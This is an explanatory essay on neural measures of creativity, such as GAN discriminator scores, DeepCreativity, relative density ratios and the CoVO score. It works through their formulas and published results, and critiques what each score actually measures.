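The two signals that train a Creative Adversarial Network, a discriminator's output and a style classifier's uncertainty, can also score works after training. Franceschelli and Musolesi built such a measure for poems, called DeepCreativity. It uses neural networks, without human raters, to score each of Boden's three criteria for a creative idea (value, novelty and surprise). The value score is a discriminator's output.

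### What a discriminator's output means

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) worked out the best possible value of D(x), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is an existing work. Write p_data(x) for how common works like x are among existing works, and p_g(x) for how common they are in the generator's output. If the discriminator sees equal numbers from both sources, the part of its training objective that depends on x is

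p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_g(x) × log(1 − D(x))

The discriminator tries to make this as large as possible. At the maximum the slope, p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), is zero, which gives

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The ideal output is therefore the share of existing works among all works like x. Dividing D(x) by 1 − D(x) gives the density ratio, p_data(x)/p_g(x). Here are some invented values:

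| Work | p_data | p_g | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in both sources | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Rare in both sources | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Common among existing works only | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| Common in the generator's output only | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The discriminator's output compares how likely a work is to have come from each of two sources, but doesn't measure how rare the work is in either. A sonnet about spring and a sonnet about tax law could both score 0.5, even if the second is a hundred times rarer in both sources.

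A low score can even be a sign of cliché. A discriminator trained on GPT-4 and human endings to the Kafka story would learn to give "second left" a low score, because GPT-4 writes it much more often than people do.

The formula is also uninformative in two extreme cases. If the generator imitates existing works perfectly, the ideal output is 0.5 for every work. If neither source would ever produce a work, the formula gives 0/0. As Goodfellow explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), training never visits such points, so the discriminator's behaviour there is undefined. A poem unlike anything from either source could therefore receive any score, even though it would be the most novel of all.

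Real discriminators may also be far from the ideal one. If the training material contains nine generated works for every existing one, a work that is equally common in both sources will score 0.1 instead of 0.5. According to *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), the formula may not hold at all for the many later GANs trained with a different loss.

A poem can score low for at least three reasons. It may be new, it may be badly written, or it may have a feature typical of machine writing, such as a rhyme the model often uses. Pangram, for example, detected machine writing, but its scores did not predict which expressions writers found creative.

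### Value, novelty and surprise

DeepCreativity's value score is high when the discriminator classifies a poem as an existing one, so a copied Dickinson poem should score very well. That is acceptable if another part of the measure checks for novelty, but the value score can also penalize a good poem for having an unfamiliar form. "Value" is too broad a name for a score that measures resemblance to existing poems.

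Novelty comes from a classifier that assigns each poem a probability for every known style. The score is 1 if the probabilities are all equal and 0 if one style gets everything. Suppose there are five styles and the classifier gives them 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An equal share would be 0.2, so the leading style is 0.4 above it. The most it could be above it is 0.8, so

novelty = 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5

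If the leading style had 0.9 and the others 0.025 each, the novelty would be 1 − 0.7/0.8, or about 0.13. Unlike CAN's loss, the score stays between 0 and 1, so it is easier to compare across poems. But a blend of old styles or a jumble can raise it just as easily.

Surprise is how much a language model's weights would change if it trained on the poem. A poem that the model already predicts well would change them very little. In ordinary training, the error for each word is one minus the probability that the model gave that word before seeing it. If the next word is "rose", the error is 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 90%, and 0.99 if the model gave it 1%. Training then passes these errors back through the network to adjust its weights.

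This is closer to the everyday idea of surprise than distance is, because it involves an expectation. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of ten equally likely outcomes. If a model correctly gives ten words a probability of 10% each, the push is 0.9 whichever word appears, even though the model has nothing to learn and no reader would be surprised. A poem full of misprints would also change the weights a lot.

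### Poems from other periods

Franceschelli and Musolesi trained the measure on 2,676 19th-century American poems and then scored poems from other periods. Poems received higher novelty scores the further they were in time from the training set.

This is a reasonable first check, since a novelty score that was the same for modernist free verse as for Longfellow would be useless. The result is also mildly reassuring because style classifiers can be confident about material they have never seen, but this one seems to have become less certain as the poems became less familiar.

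But vocabulary, spelling and layout also change over time. A dull poem about a telephone uses words in ways no 19th-century poet did, and that alone could make a classifier uncertain. The score also doesn't depend on which poem came first. If the classifier can't place an Elizabethan sonnet, the sonnet counts as novel, although it's more than two hundred years older than the training poems. This fits a definition of novelty as difference from a stated set, but it isn't what people usually mean when they call a poem original.

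The trend is also only a difference between periods, so it could hold even if the score were bad at telling an inventive poem of 1920 from a conventional one of the same year. Comparing such pairs would be a better test, particularly if the two poems used similar words. Another option would be to modernize the vocabulary of some 19th-century poems and check how much their novelty scores rose.

Either way, somebody would have to decide which poems are original. DeepCreativity's test used no human ratings, so although the measure responds to historical distance, we don't know whether readers would find its high-scoring poems more novel, more surprising or better.

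### A discriminator faces StyleGAN2

In *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether StyleGAN2's discriminator could recognize realistic faces. They slightly adjusted the random numbers used to generate a face to raise the discriminator's output. They did the same with their own measure, pseudo density, which is high when an image's embedding lies close to those of real images. Pseudo density gave better results, and they concluded that discriminator output "works badly" for high-resolution images and large modern GANs.

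That comparison relies on looking at example pictures. They also tried two earlier methods that use the discriminator's output to improve a generator's images. One discards some of the images, and the other adjusts them. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the embeddings of a generated collection with those of a real one, and a lower FID is better.

| Method | FID |
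|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 unchanged | 2.79 |
| Discriminator rejection sampling | 2.95 |
| Discriminator optimal transport | 3.44 |

Both methods had lowered FID for smaller GANs, but here they raised it. FID depends on variety as well as realism, so a higher value doesn't prove that the individual faces looked worse. The share of generated faces that fell among the real ones is more relevant, and neither method changed it much. That share should have gone up if the discriminator could pick out realistic faces.

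One possible reason is that as a generator's images become more like its training data, the ideal discriminator's output approaches 0.5 for every image. Any remaining differences may have little to do with what people notice. If so, a discriminator becomes a worse judge as its generator improves. The study had no human ratings, and Li and colleagues were promoting a rival measure. It also tested faces rather than poems, so it provides only indirect evidence about DeepCreativity's value score.

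### Relative density ratios

A discriminator-like score can still be useful for the question it actually answers, which is how two sources differ. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, estimate

r(x) = p_data(x) / (average of p_data(x) and p_g(x))

The ratio r is exactly twice the ideal discriminator's output. It ranges from 0 for works that only the generator makes to 2 for works that appear only in the real data, and it is 1 when a work is equally common in both. The plain density ratio has no upper limit. If p_data is 0.02 and p_g falls from 0.0002 to 0.000002, the plain ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, while r rises only from 1.98 to 1.9998. Because r is bounded, it is easier to estimate where one source has hardly any examples.

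The researchers get r by training a network on a formula, rather than using an ordinary classifier, because classifiers can give badly biased ratios when the samples differ in size or barely overlap. The formula's best value also gives an overall distance between the two sources, from 0 for identical sources to about 0.293 for sources with no overlap. For handwritten digits, the distance was 0.277 for a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator, and 0.135 for a GAN, which made too few 1s and 6s.

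The lowest r for any real photograph was 0.1026. Of 160,000 faces made by a diffusion model called DDIM, 159,719 (99.8%) scored below that. The published examples with the lowest scores are bright, frontal portraits with simple backgrounds and neutral or pleasant expressions, not the strange pictures one would expect if a low score meant novelty.

Xu and colleagues explain that DDIM concentrates on a narrow range of average-looking faces. That may be true, but it can't explain the whole result. The ratio depends only on the picture, so if the only problem were too many ordinary portraits, the ordinary portraits among the real photographs should have scored just as low, and none did. The network must have been using something that separates even similar-looking pictures.

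One possible explanation is that the network, which worked on raw pixels, picked up traces of the generator. The researchers had tried embeddings, but found that these tended to smooth out the differences. The network may also have memorized the photographs, since it scored the same ones it had trained on. Scoring new photographs would show how much memorization mattered.

The method may be more informative about the real pictures. A photograph with a high r is of a kind the generator seldom makes. The researchers used 40 labels that came with the photographs to see what these pictures had in common, and the strongest association was with "5 o'clock shadow". A five o'clock shadow is stubble, so DDIM probably makes too few unshaven faces. The researchers instead took the result to mean that DDIM has trouble with shadows cast by strong lighting.

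### A later score without a discriminator

Franceschelli and Musolesi have since proposed a measure that needs neither a discriminator nor a style classifier. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) introduces CoVO, short for context-based value and originality. It takes both parts from the probabilities of one language model, whose weights stay fixed:

score = log p(prompt | text) − log p(text | prompt)

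The first term measures value, and is high if the model assigns the request a high probability given the text. A good limerick, for example, makes it probable that the request was for a limerick. The second term, including its minus sign, measures originality, and is high if the model would have been unlikely to generate the text. Value here means matching the request rather than resembling an existing poem, as it did in DeepCreativity.

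In practice, each part is an average over tokens, so that length doesn't dominate. The program divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same point. Suppose a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the most likely tokens had 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratios are 1, 0.25 and 0.1, so the originality is −(ln 1 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.1)/3, or 1.23. A text containing only the model's first choices would score 0.

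By Bayes' theorem, the formula's ratio p(prompt | text) / p(text | prompt) equals p(prompt) / p(text). The prompt is the same for every candidate answer, so the least probable text overall scores highest, whatever the prompt asked for. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention this interpretation. Random letters are extremely improbable, so in theory they should score highest. Averaging over tokens stops the two parts from cancelling exactly, but the value term still protects less against nonsense than it seems to.

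Some of the published poems show both the strength and the weakness. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 generated the first three texts in the table. The same model generated the last one after being trained to raise its CoVO score.

| Request | What the model wrote | Value | Originality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy sonnet | Stevenson's "My Shadow", almost word for word | −4.49 | 0.02 | −4.47 |
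| Dark hymn | two famous lines from Henley's "Invictus" | −4.50 | 0.26 | −4.24 |
| Poignant tanka | "if your dreams / cannot comfort you, / why not try reality?" | −4.28 | 2.42 | −1.86 |
| Dark ballad | "a little silver is / an awful way / a few / and it's all." | −3.53 | 2.15 | −1.38 |

The copied poem got the lowest originality score of all the untrained model's poems. Each word of a memorized text is easy to predict from the words before it, so the score can detect copying that a discriminator would score highly. This only works if the scoring model has memorized the original, so a copy of an obscure poem could get a high originality score.

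The tanka had the highest total among the untrained model's poems. It reads well, but it has three lines, and a tanka normally has five. The ballad scored even higher but barely makes sense. The trained model once wrote only "a poem" and got one of the highest scores of all, presumably because those words echo the request.

Low probability is a doubtful sign of originality in images too. Li and colleagues tested an image generator that calculates the exact probability of each picture it makes. Its more probable pictures tended to look more realistic, but favouring less probable ones did not make its output cover more of the variety in the collection of real pictures.

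### CoVO as a reward

Franceschelli and Musolesi tested CoVO mainly by training models to score higher on it. Some versions also penalized drifting too far from the original model, which was meant to keep the writing coherent.

For poetry, they searched about 84,000 out-of-copyright poems for the longest run of tokens that each generated poem shared with any of them. For Llama 3 on familiar kinds of request, the longest run fell from 149 tokens to 8 without the penalty and to 16 with it, so the model had stopped reciting. The share of poems that followed the rules about lines also fell, from 36% to 8% without the penalty but only to 30% with it, which makes the version with the penalty a much better compromise.

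The largest gain was on NoveltyBench, where a model answers each prompt ten times and a classifier counts how many different kinds of answer it gave. (The benchmark calls this count novelty, but it measures diversity.)

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| trained on CoVO | 8.71 | 3.89 |
| trained on CoVO with the penalty | 7.13 | 4.88 |
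| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.62 | 3.51 |
| trained on CoVO | 4.52 | 3.91 |
| trained on CoVO with the penalty | 4.31 | 3.85 |

The count of different answers doubled to 8.71 without a loss of quality, but it probably overstates how many different ideas the answers contained. Franceschelli and Musolesi read the answers and found that many had similar content in different words, and the *GENIE* experiments showed that the NoveltyBench classifier is very sensitive to paraphrasing.

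The training changed little on mathematics problems. Accuracy on school-level questions rose from 77.96% to 78.12%, and the solutions became slightly more varied in wording but not in meaning.

The results can also depend on the wording of an instruction, which has nothing to do with creativity. To estimate p(prompt | text), the program adds a short instruction asking the model to work out the original request. Rewording that instruction raised Qwen's count of different answers after training from 4.52 to 6.03. Franceschelli and Musolesi treat the wording as a setting to tune, which is fair when CoVO is a training reward. This is more of a problem when CoVO is used as a measure, because two researchers scoring the same texts with the same model could get different results if they worded the instruction differently.

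Nobody has yet compared CoVO with human judgement in these tests. Franceschelli and Musolesi leave that comparison to future work. For both of their measures, we know what raises the score but not whether readers would agree with it.
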